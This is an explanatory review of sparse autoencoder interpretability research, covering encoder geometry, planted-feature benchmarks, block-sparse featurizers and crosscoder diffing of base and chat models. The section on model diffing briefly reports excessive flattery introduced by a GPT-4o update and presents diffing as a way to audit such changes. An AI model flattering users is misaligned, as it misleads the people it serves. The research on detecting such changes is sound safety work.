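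Suppose a network encodes three concepts along one direction, at strengths near 1, 2 and 3. A ReLU latent is active only on one side of a flat boundary, so if it is active at strength 2 but not at strength 1, it must also be active at strength 3. No ReLU latent can therefore pick out the middle concept. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that some networks encode information in magnitudes, and that others arrange periodic concepts such as the days of the week in a circle.

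A TopK encoder keeps only the $K$ highest-scoring latents, so whether one is on depends on the others' scores too. The region where a latent is on is a union of pyramids with their tips at the origin, which allows some curved separations, as long as the concepts differ in angle. Without offsets, doubling an input doubles every latent's score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so TopK can't separate the three strengths either. TopK also gives every input the same number of latents, while ReLU and JumpReLU can vary the number. If one concept needs a single dimension and another needs five, no fixed $K$ suits both.

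Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on data ranging from artificial sets to real activations, and report that SAEs systematically missed concepts that violated their assumptions. They also designed an encoder, SpaDE, for concepts with curved boundaries and differing numbers of dimensions, and it found some concepts that the other SAEs had missed. They conclude that no encoder is best for all data. If so, two SAEs with equally good scores can disagree because each finds a different subset of the network's concepts, and a concept's absence from one SAE is weak evidence that the network lacks it. Concepts that fill a plane or a larger subspace also raise the question of how to group latents, which block penalties address.

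### Benchmarks with thousands of planted features

Simulations with 5 or 50 features do not show whether the same errors matter at realistic sizes. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active on an average input. About 10,880 of the features form 128 family trees. Within a tree, a child feature can be active only if its parent is, and no two siblings can be active at once. Weak random correlations link features across the whole set. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, on the reasoning that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than there are features to represent.

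No design recovered the features well. The researchers scored each latent as a detector of its closest true feature by F1, which combines the share of the latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88 even though its reconstruction was poor. Supervised linear classifiers, trained with labels for the 4,096 most frequent features, averaged 0.974. These classifiers use one flat boundary per feature, as ReLU and JumpReLU latents do, so flat boundaries were nearly sufficient for these data. Most of the gap between Matryoshka and the classifiers therefore comes from what unsupervised training finds.

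Matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction, but its latents matched the true features poorly. It chooses latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what the earlier ones left unexplained. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, which increased the overlaps between their directions, matching pursuit reconstructed better but matched the true directions less well, while other designs reconstructed less well. They infer that the more flexible encoder exploits accidental overlaps. Stronger correlation between features also raised the share of variance that the SAEs explained and slightly lowered F1, as expected from hedging.

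There were four times as many features as latents, so some hedging was to be expected. The scores therefore compare how well the designs perform with too few latents. They don't show whether any of the designs would recover the features with enough latents, though the small simulations suggest that absorption would remain.

Data with planted features can also be used to check measures of SAE quality. SAEBench is the standard set of these measures for SAEs on real language models, where nobody can check the scores against true features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data and compared versions of three types of measure with the known quality of each SAE. One type, spurious correlation removal, trains a classifier on data in which two concepts always occur together, such as a profession and a gender, and checks whether deleting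 a few latents removes the unwanted concept. When it deleted many latents, its score was negatively correlated with true quality. Another type, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether deleting latents harms the classifier for one class more than those for related classes. With 500 latents deleted, it gave Gemma SAEs lower scores the longer they had trained.

The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing, which classifies labelled concepts from a few latents and covers 113 data sets. This supports the agreement between $c_{\text{dec}}$ and classification performance near an L0 of 200, because that comparison used the same kind of benchmark. It weakens part of the case for rebalanced Matryoshka SAEs, because one of the measures on which they improved, targeted probe perturbation, was less reliable. Even sparse probing had trouble distinguishing variants of one design, and for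 several measures, retraining with a new random seed changed which variant scored best.

### From planted features to language models

These experiments are decisive because the experimenter chooses how many features there are, how strongly they correlate, how deep their hierarchies go and how many are active at once. Nobody knows these values for a language model. Even the true L0 depends on the SAE. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE 25 latents for their 50 features, the best L0 was near 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most frequent features, rather than 11. Similarly, an L0 of 200 for a Gemma SAE would apply to one dictionary size and would not be a fixed property of the model.

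The simulations also assume that each feature is a linear direction and that an activation is the sum of the active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that real networks may contain structure that nobody has thought to include. They treat their benchmark as a minimum requirement, because an SAE that fails on data built to suit it is unlikely to work on harder data. A failure is therefore more informative than a success, though the size of the failure still depends on the planted correlations and hierarchies.

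They go further and argue that the bottleneck is SAEs and their training, not the assumption of straight features. Their results show that SAEs and their training are a bottleneck, at least for SAEs this narrow. But the results can't rule out a problem with the assumption, because every data set they used satisfies it. Both could be bottlenecks in a real network.

The researchers' best evidence that the planted data resemble language models is that several known patterns reappear. Matryoshka SAEs detect features well but reconstruct poorly, matching pursuit reconstructs well but detects features poorly, supervised classifiers beat SAEs, and a higher L0 catches more occurrences but raises more false alarms. Planted data that had nothing in common with real activations would be unlikely to produce all of these patterns. But a network with curved features might also produce them, and the researchers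 suggest planting other geometries to compare.

No later layer computes anything from a planted feature, so simulations can test whether an SAE finds the right directions and activates them on the right inputs, but not whether a network uses them. For "short", the evidence that the model relied on an absorbed feature came from switching off a latent inside Gemma and checking the predicted letter.

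## Penalties on blocks of directions

So far, each planted feature has had a single direction, but some features of real networks need several. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran sentences that differed mainly in one detail, such as a day, color, age or temperature, through the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The activations lay on smooth curves and surfaces, with similar meanings close together. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions changed just as gradually. Dalili and Mahdavi also changed Mistral-7B's predictions by moving activations around its rings for days and months. The output therefore depends on the position along the curve, and the true feature is the curve together with the subspace that contains it. That subspace can have more dimensions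 than the curve, as with a helix, which is one-dimensional but doesn't fit in a plane.

A block method uses a group of latents that switch on or off together to represent a feature that spans several directions. Researchers choose the size of the block, and its contents come from training, human labels or another algorithm. Any of these choices can produce a tidy block that matches nothing in the network.

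### How single directions break up a ring

An ordinary SAE can represent a curve in two ways, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture and tiling. In capture, a small fixed set of latents spans the subspace containing the curve, and all of them are active along the whole curve. In tiling, each latent responds to one stretch of the curve, so an analyst might find one latent for spring months and another for autumn months, but none for months in general.

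Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible in principle. Suppose $k$ latents span the $k$-dimensional subspace of a curve, and all inner products between different latents in the dictionary are below $1/(2k-1)$. Then an ideal sparse solver that reconstructs the curve well also captures it. For a ring, which spans two dimensions, the limit is 1/3. This is Zhao and Yu's limit on correlations, with the number of dimensions in place of the number of active variables. The theorem assumes that the dictionary already contains the right latents, so it doesn't show that training finds them. In a simulation with 512 latents, capture was best when about four were active. When more were active, many redundant latents responded at each point. Bhalla and colleagues call this pattern dilution and also found it in SAEs trained on language models.

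Dalili and Mahdavi give two reasons why single directions break up a feature. One is that too few latents may be active at a time. Let a feature have $d$ dimensions and activations of length $t$, and let the SAE use at most $k<d$ latents for it on any input. To reconstruct every version of the feature with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the dictionary needs at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

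directions, where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. Take a ring and one active latent, which may have either sign. Twelve evenly spaced directions leave an error of up to 13% of the radius, and halving that error takes 24. For a six-dimensional feature, halving the error multiplies the bound by 32. Once $k$ reaches $d$, however, $d$ directions are enough for perfect reconstruction. The bound also assumes that the feature's values fill a patch of the sphere in its subspace. A feature with only twelve possible values never needs more than twelve directions.

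In their simulation, this happens abruptly. They planted 256 features with up to 16 dimensions each and made four active on every input. A TopK SAE with 64 active latents used about 32 latents for each 16-dimensional feature, or two per dimension, probably one for each sign. With 32 active latents, the SAE used 647 latents for each of these features and explained 47% of the variance in their subspaces, down from 93%. Both SAEs used about eight latents for each four-dimensional feature.

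The second reason is the L1 penalty, which has this effect even when enough latents can be active. Suppose a ring has radius 1 and the dictionary contains the two axes of its plane, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. With $\lambda=0.1$, shrinkage reduces the code of the point $(0.8,\,0.6)$ to $(0.7,\,0.5)$ and leaves a residual of $(0.1,\,0.1)$, which is $\lambda(1,1)$. A latent along the diagonal $(0.71,\,0.71)$ has an inner product of $1.41\lambda$ with this residual. A latent stays at zero only if this product is at most $\lambda$, so the diagonal latent becomes active. The irrelevant variable $X_3$ entered the lasso model in the same way, because it was correlated with the residual that shrinkage left.

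Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any direction in the subspace other than the axes and their opposites strictly lowers the average loss, if the feature is spread evenly over a sphere and $\lambda$ is below $t/\sqrt d$. This holds even though the axes already span the subspace, and further directions also lower the loss. An exact code for $(0.8,\,0.6)$ has an L1 norm of 1.4 with the axes, 1.05 with one axis and the diagonal, and 1 with a latent that points in its direction. The objective thus favors splitting a ring even if the network represents it as a single two-dimensional feature, so this splitting is an artifact of the penalty. The proof assumes an L1 penalty and the best possible codes. It doesn't cover TopK, for which only the argument about too few active latents applies.

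### What a block objective recovers

A block removes the reward for extra directions because only the length of its code matters. The code for $(0.8,\,0.6)$ has length 1 whichever perpendicular axes the block uses. Dalili and Mahdavi built a method on this principle called SASA, which gives each block $g$ an encoder $E_g$ and a decoder $D_g$. It keeps the $s$ blocks with the longest codes and minimises

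$$\mathbb E\,\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda_{\dim}\sum_g\|D_gE_g\|_*$$

The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Penalising it shrinks the directions that a block hardly needs, so blocks of equal size can use different numbers of dimensions.

Their recovery theorem concerns a single feature spread evenly over a sphere of radius $t$ in $d$ dimensions. It assumes that one block may be active, that each block has at least $d$ directions, and that $\lambda_{\dim}$ is positive but below $t^2/d$. Under these assumptions, every optimal solution sends almost all inputs to the same block, and that block's reconstructions span exactly the feature's subspace. For example, if two blocks shared a ring ($d = 2$), each would still need both dimensions of the plane, so the penalty would apply twice.

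The theorem doesn't extend to real activations, which contain many features at once. If the dictionary is known and its blocks are orthonormal, a block version of the coherence bound guarantees that a greedy solver finds the right blocks in noiseless data when few enough are active. This guarantee doesn't cover SASA, which has to learn its blocks and chooses among them with a linear encoder. The theorem also describes the best solution, which training might not reach.

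An older paper, *On the convergence of group-sparse autoencoders* by Theodosis, Tolooshams and colleagues, proves that gradient descent brings the weights of a shallow autoencoder close to the matrix that generated the data. The autoencoder sets a whole group to zero when its total activation is below a threshold. But the data come from a group-sparse model, so the groups are real by assumption.

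Fel and colleagues spell out the assumption under which a block penalty is the right one. Each block is independently active with probability $p$, and its code is then equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of volume $V$. The activation is the sum of the blocks' contributions plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Given the dictionary, the most probable code minimises

$$\frac12\Big\|x-\sum_g D_gz_g\Big\|_2^2+\lambda\cdot\#\{g:z_g\ne0\},\qquad \lambda=\sigma^2\left(\ln V-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

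The penalty counts active blocks, and it is higher for rare features and noisy data. Assuming instead that long codes are less likely than short ones can lead to the group lasso. The derivation justifies block sparsity only for a network whose activations arise in the way it assumes. Hierarchical features such as "dog" and "labrador" violate the assumption that features switch on independently.

### Planted curves and surfaces

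Fel and colleagues' three designs differ mainly in how they compute the code. The vanilla version learns its encoder and decoder separately and keeps the $k$ longest blocks. The Grassmannian version also keeps the $k$ longest blocks, but it reuses the decoder as the encoder and makes the directions within each block orthonormal. The third version applies the block soft-threshold and adds the group lasso penalty to the objective. All three allow negative activations, because ReLU would confine a block to part of its subspace.

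They tested these designs on sums of planted lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. For each shape, they chose the block whose activity best predicted the shape's presence and measured how much of the shape's variance that block reconstructed. The average was between 0.93 and 0.97 for the three designs, close to the achievable 0.99, and about 0.53 for a TopK SAE. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it uses only one SAE latent against a whole block, and a single direction can explain at most half the variance of a circle, however good the rest of the SAE is.

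Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, ran a fairer comparison. They planted 128 features, half lines and half curved shapes, in 128 dimensions, with four active on each input. A Grassmannian design with 256 three-dimensional blocks scored 0.77, while single latents of an equally large SAE scored 0.36. Grouping the SAE's latents after training by when they were active raised its score to 0.65. Much of the information was therefore in the SAE but scattered over many latents.

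When the researchers made features tend to co-occur, the block score stayed at 0.77, while the best score for grouped SAE latents fell to 0.59. Grouping after training relies on co-occurrence, so it can combine two correlated features as if they were one. However, the experiment used twice as many blocks as features, and ordinary SAEs also handle correlated features when they have enough latents. The result therefore doesn't show that blocks would avoid hedging if there were too few blocks.

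Blocks also split features, even when the features occurred independently. Each feature either fitted into one block, needed two, or remained poorly reconstructed with eight. When a feature needed two blocks, they usually covered nearly perpendicular parts of its subspace. Every feature fitted into a single block in at least one of ten training runs, so the data didn't make any of these splits necessary. Jerpelea and Ananthram tracked 83 such pairs of blocks through training. Both blocks began to respond to the feature at about the same time, and each then specialised in what the other missed. The researchers aren't sure why.

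Changing the number of blocks did not prevent splitting, even with exactly one block per feature. Allowing more active blocks made splitting worse, and every feature split with eight active blocks instead of four.

The proposed remedy, Tournament Top-K, goes through blocks from longest to shortest and skips any block that overlaps too much with one already chosen. When two strongly overlapping blocks compete repeatedly, the one that wins more often takes over the feature permanently. On the correlated data, this raised the share of well-recovered features from 0.77 to 0.90. But because the rule treats overlap as a sign of duplication, it could suppress one of two true features whose subspaces overlap.

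### One block size for every feature

Most of these methods give every block the same number of directions. If that number is too small, a feature has to spread over several blocks, and if it is too large, unrelated features can share one. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three of their planted line features in a single three-dimensional block. An analyst who treated each block as a feature would report one three-dimensional feature instead of three separate ones. Plotting a block's codes can reveal some of these mergers, because when the features often occur alone, the codes gather along separate lines instead of filling the space between them. The plot does not reveal a merger this way if the features nearly always occur together.

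This is hard to judge in a real network. For example, Dalili and Mahdavi found a six-dimensional block in GPT-2 small that responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. GPT-2 may have one six-dimensional feature for time, or several smaller features that share the block because it had room for them.

Jerpelea and Ananthram tried the obvious remedy of mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but could not make it work. Larger blocks tend to have longer codes, so they took most of the top $k$ places, and line features ended up in three-dimensional blocks. When each length was divided by the square root of the block's size, one-dimensional blocks were selected too often. Two other variants also failed. In regression, too, no fixed weights were best for every set of true groups. Jerpelea and Ananthram calculated that the right assignment of features to blocks would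 have had a lower loss, so the obstacle was training. Once a feature had settled in a block of the wrong size, moving it would have raised the loss for a long time.

SASA's nuclear-norm penalty helps only partly. Dalili and Mahdavi ran a simulation with blocks of ten directions and planted features of one to eight dimensions. With the penalty, blocks matched to eight-dimensional features used 7.9 dimensions, but blocks matched to one-dimensional features still used 4.2, down from 7.1 without the penalty. A block that uses about four dimensions can therefore correspond to a feature with only one.

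These results make it risky to infer a feature's dimension from its block, because estimates for the same activations range from about three to ten, depending on the measure and the penalty. Fel and colleagues conclude that features of the vision model DINOv3 have about three dimensions on average, because the stable rank, which depends mostly on a block's strongest directions, levels off between two and four even for blocks of 16. By the effective rank, which they also measured and which gives weaker directions more weight, the vanilla and Grassmannian blocks used 60 to 66% of their 16 dimensions, or about ten. The group lasso blocks used only 17%, or fewer than three, which the researchers attribute to the penalty's shrinkage.

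The block size that minimizes description length is also small. Fel and colleagues counted the bits needed to transmit an activation to a fixed accuracy, including the active blocks, their codes, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Blocks save the most bits in identifying what is active. Identifying 16 active blocks among 8,192 blocks of three directions takes about 164 bits, while identifying 48 active latents in an SAE with the same total of 24,576 directions takes about 497. The total description length was lowest with two to four directions per block for the Grassmannian version and one to three for the vanilla version, where a block size of one is an ordinary SAE.

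Compression is only indirect evidence for true features. Putting two distinct features in one block also shortens the description if they usually occur together, so favoring short descriptions can produce mergers that mislead an analyst. The researchers trust the general direction of the result more than any particular block size.

### Blocks in language, vision and robot models

Dalili and Mahdavi made the most detailed comparison on a language model. They trained SASA and three kinds of SAE on GPT-2 small, each with 24,576 directions and an L0 of 120. SASA grouped its directions into 4,096 blocks of six, with 20 blocks active. The prediction score in the table compares the model's text predictions before and after reconstructions replace its activations. A score of 100% means no change, and 0% means the reconstructions do as badly as setting the activations to zero.

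| Method | Prediction score | Full absorption, first letters | Mean absorption, concept families | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 99.6% | 22.8% | 52.7% | 86.3% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 99.7% | 21.4% | 55.2% | 87.7% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 99.6% | 35.0% | 46.4% | 88.4% |
| SASA | 98.7% | 8.7% | 23.9% | 83.2% |

SASA had much less absorption but reconstructed the activations less well. Its shortfall in prediction was 1.3%, about four times BatchTopK's. It also had the lowest description score, which measures how well a written explanation predicts when a unit is active. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a block with several related values is harder to summarise in one description, but blocks that contain unrelated features would also lower the score.

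SASA's advantage on first letters depends on the settings. At an L0 of 60, its full absorption was 16.3%, against 14.8% for BatchTopK. Part of the gap at an L0 of 120 may also come from the measure, since full absorption is counted only when a letter's main latents are zero. A coordinate in an active block is rarely exactly zero, so blocks meet this requirement less often. Mean absorption doesn't have this requirement, and it was also lower for SASA, at 11.3% against 21.7% for the best SAE. The training setups also differed slightly, since SASA had normalised inputs and a warm-up period and the SAEs did not.

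On concept families, which are groups such as weekdays, countries and colors, SASA's advantage held at every L0 tested. However, the test compared a whole block of six directions with a single SAE latent, so it did not measure any absorption within a block. Another test allowed each method up to six directions and used a classifier to identify which member of a family was present, such as Tuesday among the weekdays. The classifier was right 86% of the time with SASA and 69% with the best SAE. With 24 directions, the figures were 95% and 87%. As in the planted data, the SAE contained much of the information but needed more latents to express it.

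Blocks in language models can also affect the output. In Mistral-7B, removing the month block's subspace from an activation lowered the probability that the model would name a month from 86% to 41%. Removing the subspace of the block next best at detecting months left the probability at 86%. This is good evidence that Mistral uses something in the month block, though it doesn't show that the whole block is one feature. Fel and colleagues, however, suspect that block sparsity would suit language and video no better than single directions suit curved features.

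Their best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier with neurons that each detect curves at a narrow range of orientations. SAE latents divide the orientations in a similar way, but a single Grassmannian block with 16 directions was active at all of them, and its contribution traced a closed loop as the curve turned. A pattern that repeats once per full turn accounted for 59% of the loop's variance, and patterns that repeat two and three times per turn accounted for another 18% and 12%.

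A block with 16 directions can pick up patterns from noise, so Fel and colleagues ran a control. They gave the same block an artificial signal containing only the once-per-turn pattern and noise of matching strength. Each of the two faster patterns then made up 0.04% of the variance. These patterns therefore come from the network, not the block.

The control doesn't settle whether the network has one curve feature or many. Fel and colleagues call the multiplicity of SAE latents an artifact of the method, but InceptionV1's own neurons also divide up the orientations, without an SAE. The block is a good description of what the network uses if later layers read the position on the loop, but the SAE latents might be a better one if those layers read individual neurons, each tuned to one orientation. Deciding between the two requires tests on the later layers.

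*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares three-dimensional blocks with SAEs, both trained on the same 52 million activations from MolmoAct2, a robot model that turns images and instructions into movements. The researchers edited as few features as possible to make the robot reach for a different object from the one in its instructions. They then tested these edits in new scenes and measured how much of the effect of replacing the activations outright they reproduced.

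At the layer that processed the image, about 20 blocks reproduced 85% of the effect, and about 36 SAE latents reproduced 97%. At the word for the object, two blocks reproduced 84%, and three or four latents reproduced 82%. The edits used fewer blocks than latents, but each block contains three numbers, so editing the image layer changed about 61 numbers with blocks and about 36 with the SAE. By that count, the SAE was more compact there as well as more effective. Blocks of 16 in this model had an average stable rank of about 5.3, compared with two to four in DINOv3.

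Jerpelea and Ananthram also trained block methods on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that links images to text. Most features were split among several blocks, and the researchers had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect. So a single block in a real vision model often captures only part of a feature, as in their planted data.

### Groups that come from outside the data

Other methods fix more of the grouping in advance. Li and Ren's *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization* divides an SAE's latents into five groups and halves the L1 penalty from each group to the next. The aim is to keep general and specific features in separate groups, so that "short" doesn't absorb "starts with S", and the paper reports less absorption. The adaptive lasso estimates its weights from the data, but Li and Ren chose both the number of levels and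 the ratio between them, so the SAE would have five groups even if the network's features formed two levels or ten.

Li and Ren say that negative correlations between the groups confirm a hierarchy. If these are correlations between activations, they could be evidence against one. A specific feature occurs only when its general feature does, so the two should correlate positively. Absorption makes the latents for the two features mutually exclusive, which produces a negative correlation.

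In image models, the groups can consist of image patches instead of latents. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) first divides each image into regions by clustering patches that are close together and attend to one another. One penalty encourages the patches within a region to share a small set of latents. Another discourages a latent from being active in several regions by squaring the sum of its activity over regions. A latent that is equally active in two regions therefore receives four times the penalty it would receive if it were active in only one of them.

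In layer 15 of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the overlap between a latent's active patches and its best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. But those regions came from the same clustering that defined the penalty, so the improvement shows that the penalty worked as designed but doesn't show that the latents match the network's own features more closely. The second penalty could even create errors. If two dogs stand at opposite ends of a photograph, it discourages the dog latent from being active on both. The text tokens had no groups, so they offer a more independent test. In layer 5, the share of latents whose image and text descriptions agreed rose by 4.3%. That measure still isn't fully independent, because Liao and colleagues selected the example images partly by their overlap with the same clusters.

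Human labels give the most direct control over a block's contents. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) starts from the vanilla block design and uses photographs in which people have outlined objects from 75 categories. It initialises one block per category from the patches inside the outlines. Training then rewards selected blocks for being active on an object and for reconstructing the difference between the object and its background.

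The resulting blocks are much easier to name. An AI model compared pairs of image patches on which a block responded most strongly, without being told which method had produced them. It found a specific shared meaning in 93.4% of pairs, against 59.9% for the vanilla version. In larger models with 4,096 blocks, a single block captured 42.8% of the contrast between object and background, up from 21.4%, while the variance explained fell from 80.4% to 76.9%. Starting from the outlines raised the captured contrast only to 23.6%, and nearly all the rest of the gain came from adding the objectives that reward blocks for matching the labelled objects. The score therefore confirms that DINOv3's activations contain enough information to build a block for baseball gloves, but leaves open whether DINOv3 itself represents baseball gloves as a unit.

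To test whether guidance helps beyond the labelled categories, Chang and Krutsylo withheld about half of the categories during training and later chose the best block for each. These blocks detected the withheld objects in 66% of the image crops that contained them, against 57% for the plain version, with false-positive rates near 5% for both. When training guided all the categories, the figure was 91%. Some of the benefit extends to unlabelled objects, but most of these blocks' apparent clarity depends on labelling the category first.

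## Comparing two models: features that look new but are not

Fine-tuning trains a text predictor (the base model) further, for example to turn it into a chat assistant. It usually takes far less computation than the original training, so it probably changes less inside the network. It can also introduce unwanted behaviours such as flattery. Safety researchers therefore hope to review a new model the way programmers review a software edit, by looking only at the differences. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) suggests that such a comparison could have caught the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o before its release. An ordinary evaluation would catch it only if someone had thought to test for it.

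A crosscoder compares a base model and a chat model by computing one code from both models' activations on the same text, then decoding it with a separate decoder for each model. If a concept exists only in the chat model, its latent doesn't help reconstruct the base model's activations, so its base decoder vector should shrink to zero. The lengths of the two decoder vectors then seem to show which concepts are new.

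In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic introduced the method and trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative lengths fell into three clear groups. Most latents were shared, and each model had between four and five thousand of its own. But most of the model-specific latents had no obvious meaning, which they reported as a puzzle.

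### One group for each model

Write $f_j$ for the activation of latent $j$, and $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ for its two decoder vectors. The crosscoder minimises the squared reconstruction errors of both models plus the penalty

$$\lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2\right)$$

Each decoder vector forms its own group, with its own corner at zero, so the penalty can remove the base vector while the chat vector stays long. Lindsey and colleagues considered a second version that treats the two vectors as one group:

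$$\lambda\sum_j f_j\sqrt{\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2^2+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2^2}$$

The joint norm has a corner only where both vectors are zero. Suppose the chat vector has length 1 and the base vector grows from 0 to 0.1. The sum of the norms rises by 0.1, but the joint norm rises by only 0.005, so a slight improvement in the base model's reconstruction is enough to keep the base vector nonzero. According to *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, the separate norms encourage exclusive latents and the joint norm doesn't produce them. Lindsey and colleagues used the separate norms in all their experiments. The clear division into three groups therefore depends on the choice of penalty, and a zero base vector could come from the penalty as well as from the base model.

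### Two ways to produce a false difference

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways a feature can look new when it is not. The first is *Complete Shrinkage*. Suppose both models represent a concept in the same direction, with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model. If the penalty acts as a soft threshold of 0.3 on each model's contribution separately, the chat contribution shrinks to 0.7 and the base contribution to exactly zero. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model also represents the concept, more weakly. Applying the same threshold to the joint norm would give contributions of 0.71 and 0.18, keeping the original 4:1 ratio.

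*Latent Decoupling* can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose the concept has strength 1 and is present in both models on 60 inputs, only in the chat model on 20, and only in the base model on another 20. An informative dictionary would have a shared latent for the 60 inputs and an exclusive latent for each set of 20. Leaving out $\lambda$, its penalty is $60\times2+20+20=160$. The crosscoder could instead use one chat-only latent on 80 inputs and one base-only latent on 80, for a penalty of $80+80=160$. This second solution reconstructs equally well and needs one latent fewer, which helps when the dictionary is too small. But its "chat-only" latent represents a concept that is also present in the base model on 60 of those 80 inputs. Under the joint norm, the first solution would have the lower penalty, about 125 against 160.

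Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen signs of this in Anthropic's models. The two models in a comparison had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts. They reproduced this symmetry by planting features that both models shared but often used on different inputs.

BatchTopK should reduce both problems. It has no penalty on the norms, so nothing pushes a useful base vector to zero. It also counts active latents, which should favor the informative dictionary in the decoupling example, because that dictionary uses 100 activations while the misleading one uses 160.

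### Latent Scaling

To find false differences, Minder and colleagues ignore the base decoder vector and check whether the chat vector helps to explain the base model's activations. For each latent, they find the multiple of its chat contribution that best fits a set of target vectors $y_i$:

$$\beta_j=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_i\left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-y_i\right\|_2^2=\frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\langle y_i,d_j^{\text{chat}}\rangle}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2^2\,\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

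They compute this once with targets from the base model and once with targets from the chat model, then divide the first result by the second. A ratio near 0 means the latent's content is absent from the base model on these inputs, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models.

Using two different targets distinguishes the two errors. The target for the *error ratio* is what remains of the activation after subtracting the contributions of all other latents. This remainder still includes content lost to Complete Shrinkage. The target for the *reconstruction ratio* is the crosscoder's own reconstruction, which includes decoupled content because another latent supplies it. In the shrinkage example, the error ratio is 0.25 and the reconstruction ratio is 0. In the decoupling example, ignoring shrinkage, the error ratio is 0 and the reconstruction ratio is 0.75, the share of the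 latent's 80 inputs on which the base model also has the concept. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, so neither example qualifies.

### Most of the new features were false

The main experiment compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13, the middle of the network. Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on a mixture of web text and conversations. Each had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. They called a latent chat-only if its base vector was at most a fifth as long as its chat vector.

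The L1 crosscoder reproduced the histogram with three peaks. It had 53,569 shared latents, 1,437 base-only ones and 3,176 chat-only ones. By the scaling test, 2,132 of the chat-only latents (67%) were false, with a ratio above 0.6. That limit is lenient, and only 13 latents passed a stricter test that required both ratios to be below 0.2. The BatchTopK crosscoder's histogram showed far fewer differences, with 134 chat-only latents, of which one was false, but 301 of its latents passed the stricter test.

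The L1 crosscoder also showed direct evidence of decoupling. In 109 pairs, a chat-only latent and a base-only latent pointed in nearly the same direction. A search of the BatchTopK crosscoder found no such pairs. Another group's L1 crosscoder, trained on the same two models, had the same problems.

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on other pairs of models, including two in which the fine-tuning covered only medicine or reasoning:

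| Models compared | L1: apparently new latents | L1: share false | BatchTopK: apparently new latents | BatchTopK: number false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reasoning training | 59 | 98% | 0 | 0 |

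The L1 crosscoder was least reliable in the two comparisons where fine-tuning had changed the model least. BatchTopK reported no differences in those comparisons, so it avoided false ones, but that would not help an auditor looking for a small but dangerous change.

### Which latents account for the chat model's behaviour

A latent could pass the scaling test without affecting how the chat model behaves. To check this, Minder and colleagues fed the base model's layer-13 activations into the remaining layers of the chat model. They used KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions, to measure how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. They then added the chat contributions of selected latents and measured how much the divergence fell. They used 512 conversations and reported separate results for the second to tenth tokens of each reply, where the two models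 differ most.

For BatchTopK, the researchers took the 3,176 latents with the largest difference in norms, to match the number from the L1 crosscoder, and split them into halves. The half with the larger differences cut the divergence over those nine tokens by 50%, and the other half cut it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the larger differences did no better than the other half, and sometimes worse, probably because many of the top L1 latents represent concepts already present in the base activation. Adding them again doesn't bring the base activation closer to the chat model's. When the researchers ranked the same L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the better-ranked half came close to the BatchTopK result, so the L1 crosscoder had learned useful latents that the difference in norms did not identify.

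The 50% figure comes from 1,588 latents, of which at most 134 met the cutoff for chat-only, so it supports the ranking by norms but doesn't measure the effect of those 134 alone. Much of the effect also comes from a few positions in the text. About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations at those markers alone reduced the divergence at least as much as the best half of the latents did.

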